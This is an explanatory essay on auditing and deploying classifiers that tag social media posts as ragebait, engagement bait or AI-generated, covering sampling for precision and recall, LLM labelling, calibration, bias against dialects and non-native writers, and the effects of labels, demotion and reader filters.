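Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes an audit of this kind. The company samples Facebook and Instagram posts that it acted against for breaking its rules, and reviewers label each one again as violating or not. The share found to violate the rules is the estimate of precision, which Meta gives as a 95% range. Because reviewers make mistakes, Meta may have two people label a post and a third settle any disagreement. The samples cover several languages.

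Meta gives the example of a precision of 98% to 99%, meaning that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 actions would be correct. (The page says "incorrectly identified" here, which is obviously a mistake.) With simple random sampling, getting a range that narrow would take about 2,300 labelled posts.

The method is sound, and a platform could copy it for quality tags. But Meta's precision measure covers most enforcement of the Community Standards, not the separate list of low-quality posts that Meta demotes. It combines decisions by people and machines, so it can't be used to judge any one classifier. It also doesn't count the violations that Meta missed.

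### Finding what the classifier missed

Recall takes more labeling to measure, because the missed posts are scattered among all the posts the classifier didn't flag. The simplest method is to label random posts from the whole feed until enough of them belong to the category. At a prevalence of 4.11%, it takes about 2,400 random posts to find 100 ragebait posts. If the classifier flagged 86 of those 100, its recall would be 86%, give or take 7 points. At 1% prevalence, the same margin would require labeling 10,000 posts.

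A platform that has already audited its flags can sample only the unflagged posts. Suppose it has a million posts and its classifier flags 64,200 of them. (These results are invented to resemble the ragebait case.)

1. People label 400 of the flagged posts and find that 220 (55%) deserved the flag. That suggests about 35,300 correct flags in total.
2. They label 2,400 of the 935,800 unflagged posts and find 15 that the classifier should have flagged, or 0.625%. That suggests about 5,850 missed posts.
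3. Recall is 35,300 / (35,300 + 5,850), or 86%.

The count of 15 misses is the least certain part of this estimate. A similar sample could easily have contained 9 or 24 misses by chance, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

Small counts also make estimates in published studies uncertain. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a check of 4,800 conversations that a model had classed as non-toxic, four of which were toxic. The rate was 0.083%, with a 95% range from 0.023% to 0.213%, so the true number of misses per 100,000 conversations could be anywhere from 23 to 213. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a detector flagged 3.1% of ordinary posts as toxic, while people judged 1.8% to be toxic. That 1.8% was only seven posts, so missing one more of them would lower the estimated recall by 14 points.

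The GitHub study also uses the term "false positive rate" in a nonstandard way that could mislead readers. Of 200 conversations that the model had classed as toxic, seven weren't, and the study reports this as a false positive rate of 3.5%. In the usual terminology, the model's precision was 96.5%, and the false positive rate would be the share of all non-toxic conversations that the model flagged.

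Better sampling can reduce the number of posts people need to label. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) suggests sorting the unflagged posts into groups by a classifier's score. People label a few posts from each group, then more from the groups where results vary most, and the platform weights each group's results by the group's true size. In a simulation with 1.7 million news comments, this cut the labelling by up to half. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide every label.

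Wei and colleagues' simulation also shows why auditing unflagged comments is worth the effort. Their moderation system, a list of ten words, had nearly 95% accuracy and 58% precision but caught only a third of the toxic comments. A platform that audited only flagged comments would have missed the other two thirds.

### Using a model to label the audit

Labelling thousands of posts for every tag is slow, so one option is to have a language model do it. Pinterest does this every day to estimate how many views go to posts that break its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Its system is more likely to sample popular and risky-looking posts, and it corrects for this in the estimate. In three policy areas, this sampling method increased the share of violating posts in the sample by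 6 to 11 times.

When a category is rare, the labelling model's own false positives can swamp the result. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a policy that 0.1% of views violate. If the model wrongly labels just 0.1% of the innocent ones, about half of the violations it reports will be false. When people have measured the model's recall (r) and false positive rate (f), a platform can correct for this:

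true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

The ragebait study's 4.11% is a measured prevalence of this kind. If GPT-5.4 mini had a recall of 85% and wrongly labelled 2% of innocent posts, the true prevalence would be about 2.5%. Qi and colleagues' human check covered only 200 posts, half of which the model had labelled as ragebait, so it can't establish the true prevalence.

At Pinterest, a model must therefore agree closely enough with the majority verdict of three people before it can label posts for a new policy, and people keep checking a random sample of its labels every day. A platform should also avoid auditing tags with the same model that assigned them, because a model that mistakes sarcasm for bait when it tags a post will probably make the same mistake when it checks the tag.

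### Checking the scores

If a classifier returns a score as well as a tag, the audit should test whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the posts that score 0.8 belong to the category, 60% of those that score 0.6 do, and so on. To check, a developer groups the labelled posts by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its posts that people put in the category.

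Language models tend to be overconfident. Hu tested six general models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 13 to 37 percentage points. A simple correction called temperature scaling reduced the models' average calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It converts each score s to its log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), divides them by a single number chosen to fit a set of labelled examples, and converts the result back to a score. If the number is 3, a score of 0.99 drops to 0.82, because its log-odds fall from 4.6 to 1.5.

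Temperature scaling doesn't make a classifier better at telling posts apart, because it keeps their scores in the same order and never moves a score across 0.5. One of the six models, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of harmless items both before and after scaling.

Scores calibrated on a balanced test will also be far too high on a feed. When half the posts are bait, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a post is bait. At 4.11% prevalence, the same evidence gives odds of about 0.17 to 1, or a probability of 15%. The developer should calibrate on posts from the feed, or at least adjust the odds for its prevalence.

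Scores can also help decide which posts people should check. When a reviewer took the half of the items that Hu's models were least sure about, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers were better for choosing these items than the models' own confidence ratings from 1 to 10, though the ratings were better calibrated.

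### Setting the threshold

Once the scores are calibrated, the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Flagging a post makes sense when the expected cost of missing it is higher than the expected cost of flagging it wrongly, which is true when:

probability > cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong flag and a miss are equally bad, and 0.8 if a wrong flag is four times as bad. For most quality tags the threshold should be high, because a miss only means that a reader scrolls past one more low-quality post, while an honest author can lose much of their audience to a wrong flag.

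The same reasoning applies to choosing a model. At 4% prevalence, Gemini made 11 more wrong flags than Claude for each extra harmful comment it caught, so Gemini is the better choice only if missing a harmful comment is more than 11 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one. People might well accept that trade-off to catch bullying, but they are unlikely to accept it to catch clichés.

Standard measures can hide this judgement. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of innocent items that a classifier leaves unflagged. In one of their examples, the classifier with the higher balanced accuracy catches 16 more violations than the other but also makes 64 more wrong flags. Choosing that classifier suits their purpose of comparing how often different AI systems misbehave, but a platform that tags people's posts might reasonably prefer the other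 one.

Few platforms can quantify these harms. They can instead decide what share of flags they will allow to be wrong, such as one in ten, and use the lowest threshold at which audited precision stays above 90%. If the classifier then catches only a small share of the posts in the category, the platform has to decide whether the tag is still worth using.

### Repeating the audit

An audit applies only to the model, prompt and feed that the platform tested. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models that graded essays. All five updates changed how severely the models graded, but not in a consistent direction. One update to Claude Sonnet improved a standard measure of agreement, and the next made it worse.

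Changes to the prompt can matter as much, even when the meaning stays the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging a prompt's clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, although swapping in synonyms made little difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that such instability is greatest in tasks that require interpretation, as most quality tags do. Taking a majority vote over several prompts reduced the instability but didn't remove it. Hu found that in 4 of 12 tests, swapping the answer letters for "flag" and "do not flag" made a model switch from mostly flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse.

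Repeating the whole audit after each small edit would be expensive and might not detect the change. With 400 flagged posts in each audit, a fall in precision from 90% to 87% could be due to chance. It is more efficient to run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 posts and have people label only the posts that the two versions tag differently. If the versions disagree on 300 posts and the new one is right about 200 of them, it is probably an improvement.

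The feed can also change while the classifier stays the same, because users learn to avoid the tag or an election brings a surge of angry posts. So a platform should also audit at regular intervals. If the share of flagged posts suddenly jumps, Dobi and colleagues' practice is worth copying. They label the same sample again and have experts check the posts that most affected the estimate before accepting that the change is real.

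## Whose posts are wrongly flagged

An audit of a whole platform gives a single error rate, but the wrong flags may fall mostly on one group, such as people who write in a dialect or a second language. The table below uses invented numbers to compare 1,000 posts from each of two groups. In each group, 100 posts are engagement bait.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent posts wrongly flagged | 18 of 900 (2%) | 54 of 900 (6%) |
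| Bait posts missed | 42 of 100 (42%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Precision | 76% | 64% |

The classifier makes 60 mistakes in each group, so it is equally accurate for both, but an innocent post from group B is three times as likely to be flagged as one from group A. If group B wrote only 5% of the platform's posts, the overall false positive rate would be 2.2%, and that figure alone would not show the difference between the groups.

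An average error rate can be much lower than the rate for posts about some groups. *Lost in Moderation* tested Google's moderation service on short, mostly machine-written statements about minorities. The service wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless statements overall, but the rate for those about Jewish or disabled people reached 99% in the worst case.

Some gaps between groups, however, are only noise. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten language groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test posts per group, the best and worst groups differed by about 9 percentage points on average, by chance alone. Detecting one group with an error rate 10 points higher than the others takes about 200 posts per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. When comparing false positive rates, all of these posts must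 be innocent.

Most research on whose posts are wrongly flagged concerns toxicity, hate speech or AI-text detection. None of the studies below tested the tagging of engagement bait, clickbait or generic posts, so their error rates may not apply to those tags, though the causes of the errors are more likely to apply.

### Dialects

The best-documented wrongful flags are on posts in African American English, which has its own grammar. For example, "I be out every Friday" describes something the speaker does regularly. A 2019 study by Sap and others, summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Part of the problem was the training labels. Labellers called fewer tweets in African American English offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet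 was probably in.

Some tools still have this bias. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) has the finding most relevant to ragebait tags. The study tested emotion detectors on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. About half had many features of African American English, and African American speakers of the dialect labelled those tweets. Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo, a popular detector, wrongly flagged 60% of the dialect tweets as angry, compared with 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer mistakes overall, but its false positive rate for anger was 2.8 times as high on the dialect tweets as on the others.

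Differences between the labellers probably don't explain this gap, because the dialect's speakers tended to see more anger than the other labellers did. Swearing may explain some of it. Two of the features the researchers used to identify the dialect involve profanity, and both the models and the outside labellers reacted to profanity more strongly than the dialect's speakers did. The tweets are also more than ten years old. Still, a ragebait classifier that relies on signs of anger could easily make the same mistake.

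Quality scores can have a similar bias. Developers train language models using reward models, which score how good a text is. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often preferred mainstream English to African American English, and that they matched human preferences 4% less well on average for texts in African American English. A reward score is closer to a "low quality" tag than a toxicity score is, although reward models judge chatbot answers, not posts.

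Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, found smaller differences. They tested three small language models on 60 language varieties, mostly using machine-made versions of English sentences. A model's accuracy differed by about 4 points on average between a dialect and the standard variety. But the models matched human toxicity ratings only about half the time, and similar accuracy doesn't rule out unequal false positive rates, as the invented table shows.

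### Languages with little training data

Sabadin and colleagues also ran five freely available systems on test sentences in eleven languages. The Hindi sentences were in Latin letters, which is how many people type the language. The harmless sentences were chosen to be easily mistaken for hate speech, such as ones that quoted it to condemn it, so the false positive rates are much higher than they would be on an ordinary feed. The hateful sentences contained no slurs or explicit insults. The table gives some of the results for the two largest systems.

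| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Of the eleven languages, Hindi had the lowest false positive rate on both systems, but the systems could hardly tell hateful Hindi sentences from harmless ones. A platform that looked only at wrong flags would mistakenly conclude that it treated Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard had more wrong flags in Arabic than in any other language, and more misses than in any except Hindi.

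A better model doesn't necessarily close the gap between languages. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was much better than the smallest version at separating hateful from harmless sentences in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and Hindi. The three researchers who tested the models are all connected with Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, though they didn't test any of its products.

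Some languages have far less training data than Arabic or Hindi. *AfriHate* (2025) tested GPT-4o on hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages without giving it examples. The model's macro-F1 ranged from 0.46 in Tigrinya to 0.75 in Yoruba. Some of that range may reflect differences between the datasets, and F1 combines wrong flags and misses into one score.

Posts that mix languages are also a problem, because most safety tests leave them out. For example, the invented post "Papa ke liye O negative khoon chahiye, please share" asks for blood for the writer's father. A classifier that can process only the English words would detect the request to share the post but not the reason for it.

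### Second-language writers and AI detectors

In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly labeled more than half of the essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

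The likely cause is that many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary use more predictable words. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The detectors then flagged fewer of them, even though AI had now helped write them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

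Newer results vary greatly between detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service. For five of these detectors, the table shows how many manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 were wrongly flagged, before and after a native speaker edited them.

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
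|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Polishing the English reduced false flags from some detectors and increased them from others, so advising people to improve their writing won't reliably protect them. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it doesn't measure how much worse non-native writers fare. Log-rank's default threshold may be unsuitable for academic prose. One of the researchers works for the company that supplied the manuscripts.

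These manuscripts were also much longer than most social media posts, which are under 300 words. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below that length, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI-generated text.

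People also make these mistakes without detectors. Sarah Gilbert, who helps moderate AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history, writes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026) that false accusations between users are increasing. She says the people accused are often English learners, especially from former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities. A classifier trained on readers' reports of "AI slop" may learn the same prejudice.

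A tag for generic posts could also be unfair to second-language writers if its definition rewards original phrasing. "The work was hard. My team helped me when my son was sick" is worded very plainly but says something specific, so it would not be tagged as generic under the definition suggested earlier.

### Reclaimed words and satire

Some groups reclaim slurs used against them as words of pride or affection. The same word can be friendly from one person and hateful from another, and a classifier that receives only the text may have no information about who is speaking. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs and had been labelled by members of the affected groups. Agreement between the systems and the majority of labellers ranged from slightly below chance to a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance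 and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, built mainly to check chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

The labels themselves are unreliable, which probably explains some of the poor agreement. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who collected the labels for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found an alpha of only 0.06 to 0.21 among labellers from the same group.

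People disagree less about slang without slurs, but some classifiers still wrongly flag it. Two older toxicity classifiers flagged 8% and 31% of the harmless examples of queer slang in *SLAyiNG* (2025). Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a popular toxicity service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The drag queens often used mock insults, which their friends understood as play.

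Quality tags have the same problem with satire, because a parody has to resemble its target. Someone might write, "My goldfish died this morning. Here are five things it taught me about leadership. Agree?" A classifier could reasonably tag this as generic engagement bait based on its wording, while regular readers would know that the account posts only jokes. The studies of slurs and slang don't measure how often satire is wrongly flagged. A developer can find out by collecting a few hundred posts from parody accounts and testing the classifier on them as a separate set of hard negatives.

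### Political leaning

In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose employees assess news sites. Among sites NewsGuard rated reliable, all three models called right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

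This apparent political bias may be a reaction to style. The models' reasons for calling a site unreliable often included "sensationalism", and right-leaning homepages may use more dramatic headlines. NewsGuard also considers things that a homepage may not show, such as how a site corrects its mistakes. *GenAI vs. Human Fact-Checkers* (2025) similarly found that GPT-4o treated emotive or inflammatory language as a sign of low credibility. Judging credibility this way penalises whichever side writes more emotively, whether or not its claims are true.

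The prompt can also introduce bias. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had models judge hate speech while playing characters with strong political views. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but when Llama-3.1-70B played left-wing characters, it recognised 70% of hateful posts about liberals and 63% of those about right-wingers. When it played right-wing characters, it recognised 51% and 76% respectively. All of these posts were hateful, so the figures measure missed hate speech, not wrong flags. They also don't show whether the model is biased when it isn't given a character.

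A simple way to test quality tags for bias is to swap the names of parties or politicians in a few hundred posts and count how often the tag changes. *Lost in Moderation* used a similar method on thousands of sentences, replacing words for minorities with words for majorities. Words for LGBTQ people raised the hate scores of harmless sentences on all five commercial services. Swapping names won't detect a bias against one side's writing style, so a developer should also compare false positive rates on real posts from each side.

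### Setting a separate threshold for each group

If a classifier gives one group's innocent posts higher scores, the platform can require a higher score before flagging that group's posts. In the invented table, a higher threshold for group B could cut its wrong flags from 54 to 18, the same as group A's, but the classifier would also miss more of group B's bait.

Raising the threshold for one group reduces wrong flags but misses more bait. How much more depends on how well the scores separate bait from innocent posts within that group. One toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so using the same threshold for both made little sense. But in both languages it ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones only slightly better than chance, so separate thresholds would mostly have replaced wrong flags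 with misses. Sabadin and colleagues didn't test separate thresholds, and a platform should test them before relying on them.

Critics object that separate thresholds could lead a platform to tag one person's post but not another's identical post because the two people differ in ethnicity. The platform would also have to guess or record people's ethnicity, which many would find more offensive than a wrong tag.

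The same score can mean different things for different groups. Suppose 80% of group A's posts with a score of 0.8 are bait, but only 55% of group B's are. A single threshold of 0.8 then tags group B's posts on weaker evidence. Setting a separate threshold for each group, so that a tag is equally likely to be right in both, applies the same standard to everyone.

This reply is convincing when the threshold depends on the post, not its author. Identical posts are in the same language, so a separate threshold for Portuguese never treats them differently. The same is true of dialect if the system judges it from the text alone. A threshold based on the author's ethnicity does treat identical posts differently, and fixing the classifier would be better.

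Platforms also have to decide which measure of accuracy to equalise across groups. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% in two groups, but bait makes up 10% of one group's posts and 2% of the other's. Its precision would be 82% in the first group and 45% in the second. Adjusting the thresholds to equalise precision would make the false positive rates unequal. For authors, the false positive rate probably matters more, because it is the chance that a post that isn't bait gets tagged.

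### Better labels and more context

Labellers from the affected group can correct outsiders' mistakes, provided they agree with one another. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, speakers of the dialect agreed well about anger (kappa 0.71), and better than outside labellers (0.50). Their labels revealed the models' errors. The very low agreement on reclaimed slurs shows that people who share an identity don't always agree, so a developer should measure agreement within the group before treating its labels as correct.

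Training on more varied texts has helped only a little so far. Dorn and colleagues also tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini that its developers trained further on material such as oral histories and folk tales. Latimer's false positive rate for anger was 2.6 times as high on the dialect tweets as on the others, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini. Training directly on labels from speakers of the dialect might work better, but the researchers didn't try it.

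When Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt to distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses, four of the six systems they tested improved and two got worse. ShieldGemma improved most. Its F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but largely because it gave every post a lower score, including the hateful ones. The models that wrote explanations repeated words from the definitions whichever answer they gave, so quoting a definition is poor evidence that a model applied it.

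Dorn and colleagues also gave the models examples with explanations by speakers of the dialect, but overall F1 barely changed. Information about the author or the conversation might help more with satire and reclaimed words, since it could show who is speaking. But in the earlier test on Reddit rules, adding the surrounding discussion raised GPT-5.2's score by less than three points.

### Declining to tag, and appeals

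Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. They didn't test this, and it works only if the model's scores show which cases are uncertain. For Arabic and Hindi, even the best systems' scores were a poor guide to whether a sentence was hateful.

A platform can switch the tag off in such a language until the classifier passes a test there. This would be a serious decision for hate speech because it leaves people unprotected, but for engagement bait or generic posts it only means that readers see more of them. The platform should still publish which languages have no working tag, or readers will take the lack of flags to mean that there is no bait.

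Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but only after the harm is done. AskHistorians lets people appeal when moderators suspect them of using AI, but Gilbert has still seen people leave after a false accusation. Appeals may also favour people who are confident in the platform's main language. Kath and colleagues describe how language models can draft explanations of decisions for users, which could help if the model writes well in the user's language. A platform should compare how often appeals succeed in each language. If 40% succeed in Arabic and 10% in English, the platform has good reason to audit its Arabic flags.

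## Choosing between labels, reduced reach and reader-set filters

A platform can respond to a flag by showing readers a label, sending the author a private note, demoting the post, hiding it from readers who have turned on a filter, or queuing it for a human reviewer. Authors can appeal only if they find out about the flag, which depends on the platform's choice. The choice also affects how much harm a mistake does, since a wrong label can publicly accuse an author, while a post wrongly queued for review can take a reviewer only a few seconds.

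### What a wrong flag costs

The precision figures in this table are rough suggestions. A platform should adjust them to the harm its own mistakes do.

| Action | Who sees a wrong flag | Who can contest it | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | The reviewer | The reviewer can reject it | 20% may be enough |
| Private note | The author | The author can ignore it | About 70% |
| Filter that readers turn on | Readers who check what the filter hid | Readers can turn it off, but the author may never hear of it | About 80% |
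| Demotion | Almost nobody | The author, if the platform tells them | At least 90% |
| Visible label | Everyone who sees the post | The author, through an appeal | At least 90%, and more if the label says something about the author |

The harm from wrong flags depends on whether a platform uses labels, reduced reach or reader-set filters. In an invented example, a classifier with 70% precision flags 10,000 posts, so 3,000 flags are wrong. Each post would normally get 500 views.

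- Reviewing every flagged post takes about 83 hours at 30 seconds each.
- Private notes give 3,000 authors bad advice but cost them no views.
- If 5% of readers use a filter, the innocent posts lose about 75,000 views.
- A demotion that halves reach costs them 750,000 views.
- A label leaves all 1.5 million views in place, each with a false tag attached.

Labels and demotion both need high precision, but for different reasons. A wrong label can damage the author's reputation, though the author can at least see it and object. If the platform quietly demotes a post, its author may notice only that fewer people replied and assume that the post was uninteresting.

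Human review can work with a higher share of wrong flags than the other options, but it is expensive. If only one flag in five is right, reading the flagged posts could still be worth it for scams, but a platform probably wouldn't pay people to read five motivational posts to find one bad one.

Of these actions, only a private note can reach the author before anyone else has seen the post. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) tested something similar in a randomised experiment on Twitter, where a prompt invited people to reconsider a draft if a classifier judged it offensive. People who got these prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than people in the control group. A note about engagement bait might work better, because "your post asks for a fixed word in the comments" is easier to act on and less insulting. But people who write bait usually know what they are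 doing, so the note might also work less well.

### Clickbait and nudges

The case for acting on clickbait depends partly on whether readers engage with it. In *Click me…!*, Jung, Stieglitz and colleagues (2022) counted the reactions, shares and comments on 4,410 Facebook posts published by ten British and American news outlets in one week of 2017. Posts whose headlines had unusual punctuation, such as "!!!", got about 73% more reactions than others, after allowing for topic and several other features. (The article's text gives 55%, but that is the raw regression coefficient.) They also got more shares. But posts with stock clickbait phrases in their headlines got fewer reactions and comments, so clickbait doesn't reliably increase engagement.

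The study was observational and didn't test any remedy, but Jung and colleagues discuss nudges, which are design changes that steer people without removing any options. Their closest example is FeedReflect, an earlier browser extension that dimmed Twitter posts from non-mainstream news sources and encouraged people to engage with mainstream ones. Sixteen students used it for three weeks and judged credibility significantly better than a control group.

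The test was very small, and the extension changed two things at once. It also dimmed posts based on which outlet published them, so the test doesn't show what happens when a classifier picks out individual posts and sometimes gets them wrong. Jung and colleagues doubt that many people are self-critical enough about their news habits to install such a tool.

They also suggest that reputable journalists could use clickbait techniques to draw readers to socially important news. This makes a clickbait label harder to design, because most definitions would tag a curiosity headline on an accurate article about flood defences, even though dimming it wouldn't help readers.

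### What labels do to the posts without them

A label can also change how people read posts without one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed people true and false news headlines and put warnings on some of the false ones. In the first experiment, with 5,271 people, the warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked them. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in what people would consider sharing. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect.

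Some of this extra trust is reasonable. If AI writes 30% of the posts in a feed, and a detector catches 80% of those posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, then AI wrote only 8% of the unlabelled posts, and readers are right to trust them more. But if the detector catches only 20% of AI posts, AI wrote 26% of the unlabelled ones, and a missing label is almost no evidence that a person wrote the post. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the platform publishes what share of AI posts the detector catches. The platform could also mark posts it hasn't checked, such as those too short for the detector.

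The experiments used true and false political headlines, so the effect may be weaker for a tag like "generic". It is probably strongest for "AI-generated", because people will assume that a person wrote any post without the tag.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments on that label with 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling headlines false. People assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had written the whole text without supervision.

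Readers trust a human author somewhat less when a post is wrongly labeled as AI-written. Even a correct label may reduce trust more than the author deserves if the AI only tidied the grammar. A label that states how much the AI did would be fairer, but detectors are worst at distinguishing between degrees of AI use.

Doubt can also spread to genuine posts. *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* (Mansour), by a co-chair of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, argues that people have seen so many fabricated images of war that many now doubt real reporting. The Board wants Meta to label AI-generated content better and more consistently, but does not think a post should be restricted just because it is AI-generated or even misleading. In May 2026, Meta replied that it was still assessing whether it could apply its "High Risk AI" label more often and more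 consistently, and declined to write a separate Community Standard for AI content.

The Board's principle supports labelling content rather than demoting it when a platform knows only that AI made it. The principle applies less to a tag for engagement bait, which is based on what the post does.

### Re-ranking feeds on X

The best experiment on changing reach with a language model used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign, so it didn't need the platform's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reported it in 2024 in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

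The extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed and sent it to a server, which picked out the political posts. A language model checked each of these for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as polarising if it expressed at least four.

Two experiments ran in parallel, each with its own control group whose feeds stayed in the original order. In one, the extension pushed polarising posts far down the feed. In the other, it added polarising posts it had collected from other participants' feeds. Nothing changed for the first three days, and the reordering ran for the next seven. Participants rated their feelings toward supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), both in surveys inside the feed and in one after the study ended.

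| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Feeling toward the other party, after the study | +2.11 (95% range 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (95% range −4.79 to −0.17) |
| The same, measured in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, measured in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, measured in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

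Piccardi and colleagues calculate that a change of two degrees out of 100 equals about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both ranges for the survey after the study come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The effects on anger and sadness showed up only in the feed, with no significant difference in the survey afterwards. People also did not significantly change how long they spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. This matters to a platform that fears losing business, though a larger study might detect a small loss.

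All the participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political. About a quarter of the people screened didn't meet the 5% threshold. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the effect would last. It's also unknown whether the effect would be as large in a politically quieter year.

For anyone choosing what a flag should do, the main gap is that the experiment measured effects on readers but not on authors. The model's accuracy was about as good as the agreement between trained labellers, but Piccardi and colleagues didn't report how many posts the extension moved by mistake in these feeds. If one demoted post in five were innocent, readers would still see far less hostility, but the people who wrote the innocent posts would lose their audience. A good result for readers is therefore weak evidence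 that a classifier is precise enough to be fair to authors.

Polarising posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the reordering began, so a platform that demoted them for everyone would reduce the reach of a lot of political speech. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team took care to avoid concerns about censorship and "didn't remove anything". But many people will never reach a post that appears several screens further down.

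Most participants (74.2%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. That figure includes the control groups, whose feeds hadn't changed, so it overstates how often the reordering went unnoticed. It still suggests that readers are unlikely to report wrongly demoted posts, because they don't know those posts exist.

### Filters that readers set

A reader-set filter avoids much of this problem because it hides posts only from readers who chose to use it. Most existing filters target AI content. Egbon (2026) reviewed the options in a November Engadget article, *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms*, and found that some sites offer filtering tools, while on others filtering takes some dedicated effort from readers.

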